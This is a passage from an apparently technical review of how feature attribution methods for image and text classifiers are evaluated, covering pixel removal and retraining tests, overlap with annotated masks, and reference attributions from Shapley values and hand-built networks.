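If mid-grey replaces the removed pixels, removing pixel A changes nothing because A is already mid-grey, while removing B or D brightens the picture and raises the output. "Object" now scores 1.165, which beats the exact contributions' score of 1.169. The exact contributions are still correct, but they were defined relative to black. Relative to mid-grey, they are (0, −2, 0.75, −1.5, 0, 0), as shown in the last row of the table.

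An attribution measured from one replacement value and tested with another is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to its quality. In a linear model, using the same value for both removes this disadvantage. In a deep network, that may not be enough. In Kakati and Puhan's test, integrated gradients did far worse when its paths started from the mean colour, which was also the replacement value, than when they started from noise.

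### A replacement fitted to the network

Picard and colleagues conclude from their results that a replacement should depend on the model but not on the image being explained. Networks differ in which inputs work as an empty picture, and a fill computed from the image restores some of its content. Their example is a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If an attribution correctly highlights the snow and a generative model replaces it with more snow, the output hardly changes and the correct attribution gets a bad score. They also show that a generative model can reconstruct nearly the same picture after two quite different sets of pixels are removed, so both sets would get similar deletion scores.

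They propose their own replacement, an image computed to bring all the activations in the network's penultimate layer as close to zero as possible. The last layer's output then depends almost entirely on its fixed bias terms. To keep the image from turning into static, they hold the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. The code fills in removed pixels by copying from this image. In their measurements, this replacement removes information more efficiently than the 11 standard ones while staying closer to the training distribution.

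The proposal's optimisation may not find the best image, as the paper acknowledges. Each network also needs its own image, so scores for two networks no longer come from the same test. An image with zero activations does well on the paper's measure of strangeness almost by construction, because its distance from the training data can't exceed the length of the shortest training vector. This bound applies only to the complete replacement image, not to a photograph with patches of it pasted in. A better trade-off between the two measures also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate.

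### Retraining after removal

Another response is to keep a crude replacement and accustom the network to it. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, for remove and retrain:

1. Compute the attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Do the same for 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set, five times over.
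4. Measure accuracy on the altered test set. A larger fall means a better attribution.

They applied this to 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections and added two controls that ignore the model: a random order and a Sobel filter, which picks out edges. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random order at every fraction of pixels removed on all three collections, and SmoothGrad also did worse. Only two relatives of SmoothGrad clearly did better than the random order: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

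Retraining makes the result hard to interpret because the retrained network is not the one that the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and their toy example shows why it matters. They generated 16 features that shared a noise term, only four of which carried information about the label. They fitted a least-squares model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until those 12 were gone.

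They present this as a success for ROAR, but the original model does use the 12 features. These features contain the shared noise, so least squares gives them non-zero weights to subtract that noise from the four informative features. An attribution faithful to this model should give them some credit. After retraining, a new model does not need them. ROAR therefore measures which features are necessary given the data. Pixel flipping without retraining stays closer to what the original model computes, but it uses out-of-distribution inputs.

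*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that the signs of the attributions partly explain ROAR's results. ROAR removes the highest values first, so pixels with negative attributions are removed last. These pixels often lie on the object. They may support a second label that shares features with the first, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the object from them. Softmax makes such cases more common because a pixel that adds 1 to the correct label's logit and 2 to another label's can lower the correct label's probability, even though it is evidence for that label. The remaining negative pixels violate ROAR's assumption that removing the top pixels removes nearly all the useful information.

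Sorting by absolute value fixes this leak. In Cai and colleagues' example, which used integrated gradients and removed 90% of pixels, sorting this way made accuracy after retraining 6% lower than with random removal, so integrated gradients beat the control. Hooker and colleagues report a consistent result in their supplement. Squaring attributions ranks pixels by absolute value, and the three basic methods did slightly better than random once their attributions were squared. However, squaring explains only a small part of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead.

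Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the top pixels, replacing the rest, retraining, and counting high accuracy as good. This measures only whether the attribution found useful pixels, not whether it found all of them. Retraining just the final layer, on 10% of the data and for 10% of the usual training time, makes the test 100 times faster. The speed matters because ROAR requires computing an attribution for every training image as well as training the new networks. However, Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top pixels, with full retraining, and nearly all the methods scored about the same.

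### Hiding the holes

Even when the fill is meaningless, a retrained network can get information from the pattern of removed pixels. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so its pixels are replaced with grey, and the retrained network learns to detect the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

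Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They trained a network on nothing but the positions of the removed pixels, with no colours at all. It reached almost 80% accuracy for one method, against 85% for a network with the full pictures. They separate the leak from the rest with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Write $C$ for the label, $M$ for the set of removed positions and $x'$ for the altered picture:

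$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The third is the information that the shape would add to the altered picture, which is zero when the hole is plainly visible because the picture already shows its shape. With a fixed fill colour, the third term therefore does not reduce the leak from the hole's shape.

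One way to make removed pixels hard to detect is to set each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. If some neighbours are also missing, the equations for all the missing pixels have to be solved together. Adding a little random noise stops a network from recognising the averages.

Rong and colleagues tested the effect of the fill by ranking eight methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first. With a fixed colour, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0, and a smoothed form of integrated gradients was worst of four on the first test and best on the second. With the new fill, the correlation rose to about 0.6 and that method came first on both. Rankings with and without retraining also had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94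 for the two orders of removal. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining and call the result ROAD, for remove and debias. Scoring one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 with retraining.

Two tests can agree and both be wrong if they share a bias, and there is evidence of one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurs finished attribution maps or applies max-pooling, which spreads the highest values to their neighbours. Neither operation uses the model, so neither can add information about it, yet both improved the average ROAD score in most comparisons. Similarly, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps brought it level with Grad-CAM under ROAR. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network or an interpolation formula can reconstruct an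 isolated missing pixel much more easily than a solid region. Wang and Wang found the opposite bias at the start of ordinary pixel flipping, where scattered holes did more damage.

Cai and colleagues also object to new fills of this kind because most attributions are defined relative to a particular replacement value. A test that uses a different value can be biased, as the mid-grey example shows.

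### Subtracting one curve from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed the symmetric relevance gain in 2024. It is the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve, the same subtraction that Kakati and Puhan use. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) adopts it on the grounds that each curve alone ranks methods inconsistently when the replacement changes.

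The subtraction cancels harm that a replacement does regardless of which pixels it replaces, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the replacement that a linear model shows. In any linear model, the two areas have a fixed sum, as the insertion and deletion areas of the six-pixel image do. The symmetric relevance gain is therefore a constant minus twice the deletion area, and it ranks attributions exactly as deletion does, whatever the replacement. With mid-grey, "object" still scores better than the exact contributions.

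The pattern is less neat in deep networks, but the ranking of attribution methods still depends on the replacement. Picard and colleagues found this on a ResNet50, where they computed the gain for 12 methods and 10 replacements. The original study compared six methods and found more stable rankings. Picard and colleagues attribute that stability to its replacements, which kept the picture ordinary and removed little information.

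### Running several replacements and a random order

No single replacement is an accepted standard, so a comparison should use several different kinds, such as a constant colour, noise, a blur and an interpolation. These should include the replacement each attribution was measured against. The comparison should report each method's best and worst rank as well as its average, because the average alone doesn't show whether a method ranks first with black and last with noise.

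Kakati and Puhan's results with two replacements, mean colour and a blur, show how this choice changes a claim. On the smaller network, the 95% confidence interval for MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP was 0.22 to 0.35 with mean colour and 0.003 to 0.118 with the blur. On the larger network, the interval with the blur included zero. MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients with noise references is much more reliable than its lead over MambaLRP, because the lower end of the interval was above 0.95 on both networks with both replacements.

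Every comparison should include the curve for random removal orders, averaged over many draws. For the six-pixel image, this average curve is a straight line from the output for the intact image to the output for the fully replaced one.

| Replacement | Exact | "Swapped" | "Object" | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.25 | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.5 |
| Mid-grey | 1.169 | 1.202 | 1.165 | 1.138 |

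All three attributions comfortably beat chance when removed pixels are replaced with black. With mid-grey, they all do worse than chance, even the exact contributions, which is a sign that the test doesn't suit attributions measured from black. Without the last column, "object" would seem to win narrowly in the second row.

The random order should also remove units of the same size and shape as the method it is compared with, because scattered holes damage the image whichever pixels they remove. Random patches are a fairer control for Grad-CAM, and random pixels for a plain gradient.

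## Scoring overlap with an annotated region

Overlap scores leave the input unchanged, so the scoring step needs no replacement value and never runs the model on an altered picture. It needs a mask instead. The procedure for IoU is:

1. Draw or generate the mask $M$ for the input.
2. Choose the highlighted set $H$. One way is to rescale the attribution so that it runs from 0 to 1 and keep every feature at or above a threshold. Another is to keep the $k$ features with the highest attributions, where $k$ is the number of features in the mask.
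3. Divide the number of features in both sets by the number in either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}.$$

4. Average the result over all inputs.

In the six-pixel image, the mask contains B, C and E, so $k = 3$. The three largest exact contributions belong to A, B and C. B and C are also in the mask, and the two sets together cover four pixels, so the IoU is 2/4. "Object" highlights B, C and E, so its IoU is 1.

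The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest attribution and reports the share of inputs for which that pixel lies inside the mask. The share of mass uses every pixel, dividing the attribution inside the mask by the total. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses the share of mass together with rank accuracy, the fraction $r$ of the mask covered by the top $k$ pixels, where $k$ is the number of pixels in the mask. The two sets have $k$ pixels each and $rk$ in common, so their union has $2k - rk$ and their IoU is $r/(2-r)$. Since this increases with $r$, rank accuracy and IoU rank methods identically on any single image.

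| Attribution | Top three pixels | IoU | Top pixel in mask? | Share of mass in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | A B C | 0.5 | no | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| "Offset" | A B C | 0.5 | no | 11/22 = 0.5 |
| "Swapped" | B A C | 0.5 | yes | 5.6/10 = 0.56 |
| "Object" | B C E | 1.0 | yes | 9/10.5 = 0.86 |

No attribution in the table scores lower than the exact one. The model gets 4 of its 10 units of output from A, which the annotator left out, and nothing from E, which the annotator included. An attribution can only score higher by misrepresenting the model, as "swapped" does when it moves 0.6 from A to B. When the reference is a hand-drawn mask, these scores therefore measure plausibility. A low score may mean that the attribution is wrong or that the model uses the background, and the score alone doesn't show which.

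"Offset" ties with the exact attribution on the share of mass only because the mask covers exactly half the pixels. If the mask were just B and C, the exact attribution would still score 0.5, but "offset" would score 9/22, or 0.41. Adding a constant to every pixel's attribution moves the share of mass towards the fraction of the picture that the mask covers.

### Thresholds and coarse maps

Keeping the top $k$ pixels uses only their order. A fixed threshold also depends on how the values are spread. Dividing each attribution by its largest entry, as in the example of removal by value, gives an IoU that depends heavily on the threshold:

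| Threshold | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Offset" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Object" | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

"Offset" scores higher than the exact attribution at three of the four thresholds. If the code subtracts the smallest value before dividing, "offset" becomes identical to the exact attribution. A reported IoU is therefore hard to interpret without both the threshold and the rescaling method.

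Averaging over many thresholds avoids having to choose one. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, rescale each attribution to between 0 and 1, apply 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and compare the results with object outlines from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-level labels. They are testing their own method, ERIG, a variant of integrated gradients that shares out each step's change in output more evenly among the pixels. It gets the highest IoU on all six networks, three of which appear here:

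| Method | ResNet101 | ViT-Base | DeiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.162 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.115 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.078 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.047 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| IDGI | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

IDGI, which weights pixels by their squared gradients, comes last here, although it is near the top of the same paper's deletion test. One likely reason is that squaring produces a few very large values. Suppose an attribution gives B 100, C 3, E 2 and the other pixels 0. Its top three pixels match the mask perfectly, but only B reaches any of the 19 thresholds, so the average IoU is 1/3. Some of ERIG's lead may therefore come from its flatter values rather than better locations. Scoring the top $k$ pixels for every method would show how much.

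All the scores are also low. On ResNet101, IDGI sorts 63.2% of pixels correctly into object and background. Since it highlights almost nothing, that figure must be close to the background's share of the picture, so the object takes up about 37%. A map that highlights the whole picture would therefore get an IoU of about 0.37, more than twice ERIG's score. The same estimate gives 0.30 or more on the other five networks, where ERIG never exceeds 0.162. An IoU table should include this map as a control, for the same reason that a pixel-flipping comparison needs a random order.

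A map's coarseness also limits its IoU. If Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 map for a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 256 pixels. When a 10 by 10 pixel object lies inside one cell and the threshold keeps only that cell, the IoU is 100/256, or 0.39, even though the location is as precise as the map's resolution allows. Coarseness helps with large objects, because a broad blob fills more of the outline than scattered pixels do. Arras and colleagues criticise IoU for favouring attributions that cover the whole object, when a classifier may need only part of it.

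### Overlap with marked words

In text, the mask is a set of words or sentences. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify an answer, called rationales. It counts a highlighted passage as a match if its IoU with a marked passage, counted in words, is above 0.5. An exact match would be too strict, since one extra word would prevent it, usually without changing the meaning. Precision is the share of highlighted passages that match, recall is the share of marked passages found, and IoU F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Token F1 combines precision and recall in the same way, but computes them over single words.

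Suppose the six features are consecutive words, with "B C" and "E" marked. The exact attribution's top three words form the passage "A B C", whose IoU with "B C" is 2/3. This counts as a match, so precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and IoU F1 is 0.67. If the method highlights only its top two words, "A B" has an IoU of 1/3 with "B C", and IoU F1 drops to 0, while token F1 falls only from 0.67 to 0.4.

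The cut-off can change the result on real data. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model in which one part selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. On movie reviews, training the selector on human rationales raised IoU F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285. DeYoung and colleagues consider such a model's selections faithful by construction, because the classifier receives no other input. Yet without human rationales in training, the selections got an IoU F1 of almost zero, even though the model classified reviews well, with an F1 of 0.92.

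When a method gives every word a number, ERASER varies the threshold and takes the area under the precision-recall curve. This score, too, has to be compared with chance. On CoS-E, a set of short multiple-choice questions, a random order scores 0.594, presumably because people marked much of each text. The gradient scores 0.585 and LIME 0.544.

The masks are also uncertain. Annotators often mark enough evidence to justify an answer and then stop, so an attribution can lose points for highlighting other evidence that is just as good. For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive marks for some of the test data. Even then, annotators disagree. Individual annotators averaged an F1 of 0.80 against the majority's choice of words on movie reviews, and 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

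### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

Overlap with an expert's marks is a natural test in medicine, where a doctor wants the map to point at the disease. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven did worse than radiologists. Later work has reused their dataset, CheXlocalize, and its two scores. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes these as the hit rate (the pointing game) and mean IoU, averaged over true positives, false positives and false negatives.

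Saliency maps are still less accurate than radiologists at locating findings. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of 520 findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point of a finding placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

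The hit rate also depends on the disease. At one hospital, DenseNet-121 scored 96.4% on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), compared with 48.7% over all findings. The heart is an easy target because it is large and near the middle of the picture. Arras and colleagues point out that guessing the centre of a picture does well in the pointing game. A high IoU is harder to achieve because the score drops when a map is too broad. In *SHAMSUL* (2023), Grad-CAM's best mean IoU for any disease was only 0.234, again for cardiomegaly, and its maps covered much more of the image than the expert's outlines.

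Radiologists' outlines also vary. *CheXseg* (2021) trained a network to draw outlines, and its IoU with the reference was 156% higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and 30% higher for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). It did worse on most other findings. Given the large gap on atelectasis, the radiologists' outlines must have differed considerably from the reference, so an attribution's low IoU for that finding may partly reflect disagreement among experts.

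### Masks based on what the model can use

A mask can test faithfulness if there is independent evidence that the model relies on the marked region. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) used X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". They added a small, barely visible patch of noise to every normal image and trained a network on the result. When they put the patches on the pneumonia images instead, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so the network was relying on the patch. This check is essential because a model may ignore a planted feature. A faithful attribution would have highlighted the patch, and so would have scored close to zero against a radiologist's outline of the lungs.

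FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers, had an IoU of 0.528 when the mask was the patch and the number of top pixels matched the number in the patch. SmoothGrad had 0.045, the plain gradient 0.017 and Grad-CAM 0.000. Bhalla and colleagues observe that Grad-CAM tends to highlight the centre of the image and can't highlight pixels at the edge. Their own method scored 0.821, but it first retrains the network to be robust to the removal of irrelevant pixels, so its attributions explain a slightly different network from the original.

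**Image grids.** Joining photographs of different classes into a grid gives a mask without an annotator. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, use grids of two by two photographs, each of which the network recognises on its own with at least 99% confidence. In the existing test they start from, the grid pointing game or GridPG, the score for a class is the share of positive attribution that falls on its own photograph:

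$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{photo } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)},$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, this is a share of mass, and a uniform map gets 1/4.

GridPG assumes that the evidence for a class comes only from its own photograph. This assumption can fail when two classes look alike. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the features of one dog affected the output for the other. An attribution that correctly shows this effect gets a lower score.

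Rao and colleagues therefore propose DiFull, which rewires the network so that each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The other three photographs can't affect that classifier's output, so any attribution to them is an error. To make the test harder, two opposite corners of the grid show the same class. The extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found that Grad-CAM highlights both corners, although only one can affect the output being explained. Grad-CAM averages each gradient over the whole grid before weighting the activations, so similar features get similar weights wherever they are.

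The plain gradient and integrated gradients score almost perfectly on DiFull because the slope for a disconnected pixel is zero. Passing DiFull is therefore a minimum requirement and doesn't show that an attribution is good. On GridPG, the same methods put positive values outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it.

Much of Grad-CAM's advantage on GridPG comes from the layer at which Rao and colleagues apply it. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, and integrated gradients localise about as well when applied to that layer. Even when computed at the input, integrated gradients outscored Grad-CAM on a VGG19 network after smoothing with a filter 257 pixels wide. The smoothing lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel before the score discards the negative ones.

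CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark of Arras and colleagues, controls where the useful information is in each image. It contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions about them. The 39,761 simple questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, each concern a single object, whose outline is the mask. The network answers 98.2% of them correctly. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparing or relating objects, and each has several masks because there is no single way to decide which objects matter.

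On the simple questions that the network answered correctly, layer-wise relevance propagation put 85% of its mass on the target object, integrated gradients 71% and guided backpropagation 58%. These figures are meaningful only if the network relies mainly on the target. As a check, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which can only be answered from the target object. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02. This supports using the masks as a reference, though it doesn't guarantee their validity the way DiFull's wiring does.

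The choice of replacement value also affects this test because it changes the attribution. Integrated gradients scored 71% when measured from a grey image but only 27% from a black one. The grey surface is irrelevant to the answer, but every grey pixel differs from black, and that difference can affect the network's output. Some of the attribution outside the mask may therefore be correct for a comparison with black, but it still lowers the score, so the test favours replacement values that match the background.

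Arras and colleagues also used the test score to choose the settings for each method and the best of ten ways to combine the three colour channels into one positive number per pixel. The combinations that scored best on share of mass involved squaring. In the six-pixel example, squaring every value raises the share for "object" from 0.86 to 0.96 without changing the order of the pixels. The share also depends on the size of the target. For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, SmoothGrad's share rose from 60% to 80%.

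### Sizes and signs inside the region

Even a mask taken directly from the model's wiring leaves much unmeasured. In the six-pixel model, only A, B, C and D have non-zero weights. With those four as the mask, the exact attribution finally gets full marks, but so do some very bad ones:

| Attribution | IoU, top four by absolute value | Share of positive mass in mask |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
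| Reversed (1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong signs (4, −3, 2, −1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Offset" | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| "Object" | 0.6 | 0.81 |

"Object" now scores lower because it credits E, and "offset" scores lower because it places some of its mass on E and F. But the reversed attribution still gets 1 on both scores, even though it ranks the least important of the four pixels as the most important. Multiplying the exact attribution by 100 would also leave both scores at 1.

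Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, try to account for the signs of attributions. They build mosaics from two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. Positive attribution on the target photographs and negative attribution on the others count as correct, and the reverse counts as wrong. This lets them compute standard classifier scores. Precision is the share of positive mass that falls on the target photographs, as in GridPG. Sensitivity is the positive mass on the target photographs divided by the total absolute attribution there. The wrong-signs attribution has a sensitivity of 6/10, compared with 1 for the exact one.

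However, sensitivity is a valid measure only if everything in a photograph of the target class supports that class. Part of a dog may look like a cat and lower the score for "dog". If the true contributions were (4, −3, 2, −1, 0, 0), the correct attribution would have a sensitivity of 0.6, and replacing its negative values with zeros would raise that to 1. Many methods also produce no negative values. Of those that Fresz and colleagues tested, only integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP and B-cos (a type of network with built-in attributions) could be scored on more than precision.

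## Obtaining reference attributions

A reference for squared error must assign a value to every feature, not just mark a region. There are three ways to get one: calculate the Shapley values of the model being explained, build a model whose structure determines each feature's contribution, or generate data from a known formula and train a model on it.

### Exact and sampled Shapley values

The Shapley formula uses the model's output for every subset of the features, so calculating it directly for $n$ features takes $2^n$ runs of the model, or 64 runs for six pixels. At a thousand runs per second, 16 features take about a minute, 30 take 12 days and 50 take over 35,000 years.

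In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared ways of estimating Shapley values from a limited number of runs. Their tasks fall on both sides of this limit, so they needed several kinds of reference.

| Task | $n$ | Subsets | Reference | Most runs per estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 16 | 65,536 | every subset | 3,200 |
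| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | tree algorithm | 6,000 |
| Income, by state | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 200,000 sampled runs | 10,000 |
| NHANES I (health survey) | 79 | 6.0 × 10²³ | tree algorithm | 15,800 |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | tree algorithm | 20,200 |

Each picture was cut into a 4 by 4 grid, and a vision transformer's logit was recorded for all 65,536 subsets of the patches, with the removed patches replaced by grey. The 30 pictures required almost two million runs.

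The result is exact, but only for patches. Summing correct pixel attributions within a patch does not generally give the patch's Shapley value. For example, suppose $f = x_1x_2x_3$ is evaluated at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement value. The three pixels play the same role, so each gets 1/3. If pixels 1 and 2 form a patch, the patch and pixel 3 are the only two features, and each gets 1/2. The pixel attributions within the patch sum to 2/3, so a perfect pixel attribution would appear wrong.

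**Trees.** Decision trees allow a shortcut. A tree's output is the value of the leaf that the input reaches, and a forest averages many trees. Shapley values add up across a sum of models, so it is enough to work out each leaf separately. Suppose an input reaches a leaf of value $c$ only when $p$ particular features keep their own values and $q$ others take their replacement values. One of the $p$ features changes the output only if it enters after the other $p-1$ and before all $q$. Its share is therefore

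$$c\,\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!},$$

and each of the $q$ features gets $-c\,p!\,(q-1)!/(p+q)!$. The work grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of subsets. For their random forests, Liu and colleagues used a tree algorithm called TreeProb and replaced removed features with their means. A general neural network has no leaves to add up, so this route is closed to it.

**Sampling.** If neither approach works, a long sampling run has to serve as the reference. The simplest procedure draws a random order, adds the features one at a time, records each change in the output and averages over many orders. In the six-pixel model, one order already gives the exact answer. Other estimators sample subsets. They rely on the fact that the Shapley formula is a weighted sum of outputs,

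$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \rho_i(S)\, f(x_S),$$

where the weight $\rho_i(S)$ is positive if $S$ contains feature $i$ and negative if it doesn't. One run on one subset then contributes to the estimate for every feature.

In the income task, each "feature" is the training data from one of the 50 US states, and the output measures how well a model trained on a group of states predicts the incomes of people in Pennsylvania, so every run requires training a model. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 runs per state to compute the reference, 20 times the largest number they allowed the estimators. The same method works for input features, though a sampled reference always contains some noise.

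### A network that counts colours

A hand-built network provides a reference without any such calculation, since its designer knows what every weight does. Designing the data and training a network on them in the usual way can give a wrong reference, because the network may ignore some of the features that distinguish the classes. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with two classes of one picture each. The first picture had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A network trained on the two pictures classified both correctly. It still got 100% when it saw only the edge objects, but 50%, which is chance, when it saw only the central ones, so a reference that credited both objects would have been wrong about this network.

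The experiment shows that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using the features its designer intended. It doesn't show how often this happens, because training on only two pictures did little to make the network learn both objects.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand as well. Their main network finds the most common colour in a picture. Each picture has four patches, each in its own colour, on a nearly black background with red, green and blue values of (20, 20, 20). About half of the pixels inside each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour. The network works as follows:

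1. Write $R(z) = \max(0, z)$ for a rectifier. For whole numbers, $R(R(x-i) - R(x-i-1))$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise.
2. The difference between two such steps, one at $N-1$ and one at $N$, is 1 only when $x = N$.
3. Three of these detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values. Adding their outputs, subtracting 2 and applying a rectifier gives 1 only if all three match the target colour.
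4. Convolutional layers add up the ones, so the logit for each colour is the number of pixels of that colour. A softmax comes last.

The reference assigns +1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of another patch colour and 0 to the background. These values have the right sign for a pixel's effect on the winning colour's probability, but not the right size. Suppose three colours have 100, 98 and 50 pixels. The reference assigns −1 to pixels of both the second and third colours, but one more pixel of the second lowers the winner's probability from 0.88 to 0.73, while one more of the third has almost no effect.

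Zhang and colleagues accordingly don't use squared error. They divide the positive attributions by the largest one and the negative attributions by the size of the most negative one, then compute soft versions of precision and recall. With $a_j$ for the rescaled attribution and $g_j$ for the reference,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

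Precision and recall are combined into three F1 scores, one for the positive values, one for the negative values and one for all values regardless of sign.

These formulas treat all relevant features as equally important. In the six-pixel model, the reference would be 1 for A to D and 0 for E and F. The exact attribution rescales to (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0), which has a precision of 1 but a recall of 2.5/4, so its F1 is 0.77. "Offset" gets 0.78 and "swapped" gets 0.82, both higher than the exact attribution because their values are more even. The score is therefore suitable for the colour counter but not for a model whose relevant features contribute unequally.

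A method passes the test if its F1 is at least 0.5. A method that fails is unreliable on at least one network, but one that passes may still fail on others. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, which looks almost black. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when signs were ignored. LIME's result depended on which software divided the picture into patches.

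### Insertion and deletion against known answers

The hand-built networks can also be used to check insertion and deletion against a known answer. In a simpler setting, Zhang and colleagues built a network that counts the white pixels in a black-and-white picture and returns the remainder when that count is divided by 30. They ranked 11 entries by F1, by insertion and by deletion. The rank correlation with F1 was 0.94 for insertion and 0.98 for deletion.

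This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests had to be changed. Removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged, so the final output doesn't show how many white pixels have been removed. The modified tests instead compare the outputs before and after each pixel's removal and count every change as a success. Only removing a white pixel changes the output, so the tests count white pixels. The reference marks exactly the white pixels, so agreement was nearly guaranteed.

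The usual insertion and deletion tests can be run on the colour-counting network. Across eight methods, the correlation between test scores and F1 for positive pixels was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. Zhang and colleagues then simulated a trained network's erratic response to out-of-distribution inputs. They added detectors that switch on for any colour outside the planned set and connected them at random to the counting layers. These colours include black, the replacement colour in both tests. The correlations fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion.

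The exact figures are doubtful. The paper lists the ranks of the eight methods with the extra detectors in place, and recalculating the correlations from those ranks gives −0.36 for insertion and −0.19 for deletion. Its appendix says that insertion restores pixels in ascending order of attribution, which would reward bad attributions unless the wording is a slip. With only eight methods, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance at the 5% level. Whichever figures are right, the experiment gives no reason to trust either test when the replacement is a colour that the network can't handle. In the published ranks, integrated gradients comes first on both tests but seventh of eight on F1.

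### Unit tests with squared error

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, took the same idea further by building a set of small networks, each with one kind of behaviour, and pairing each with matching synthetic data. They compare the approach to unit tests in software, which check one function at a time. For most of the tabular networks, the default score is MSE against a reference attribution. Four of the results show how much the reference matters:

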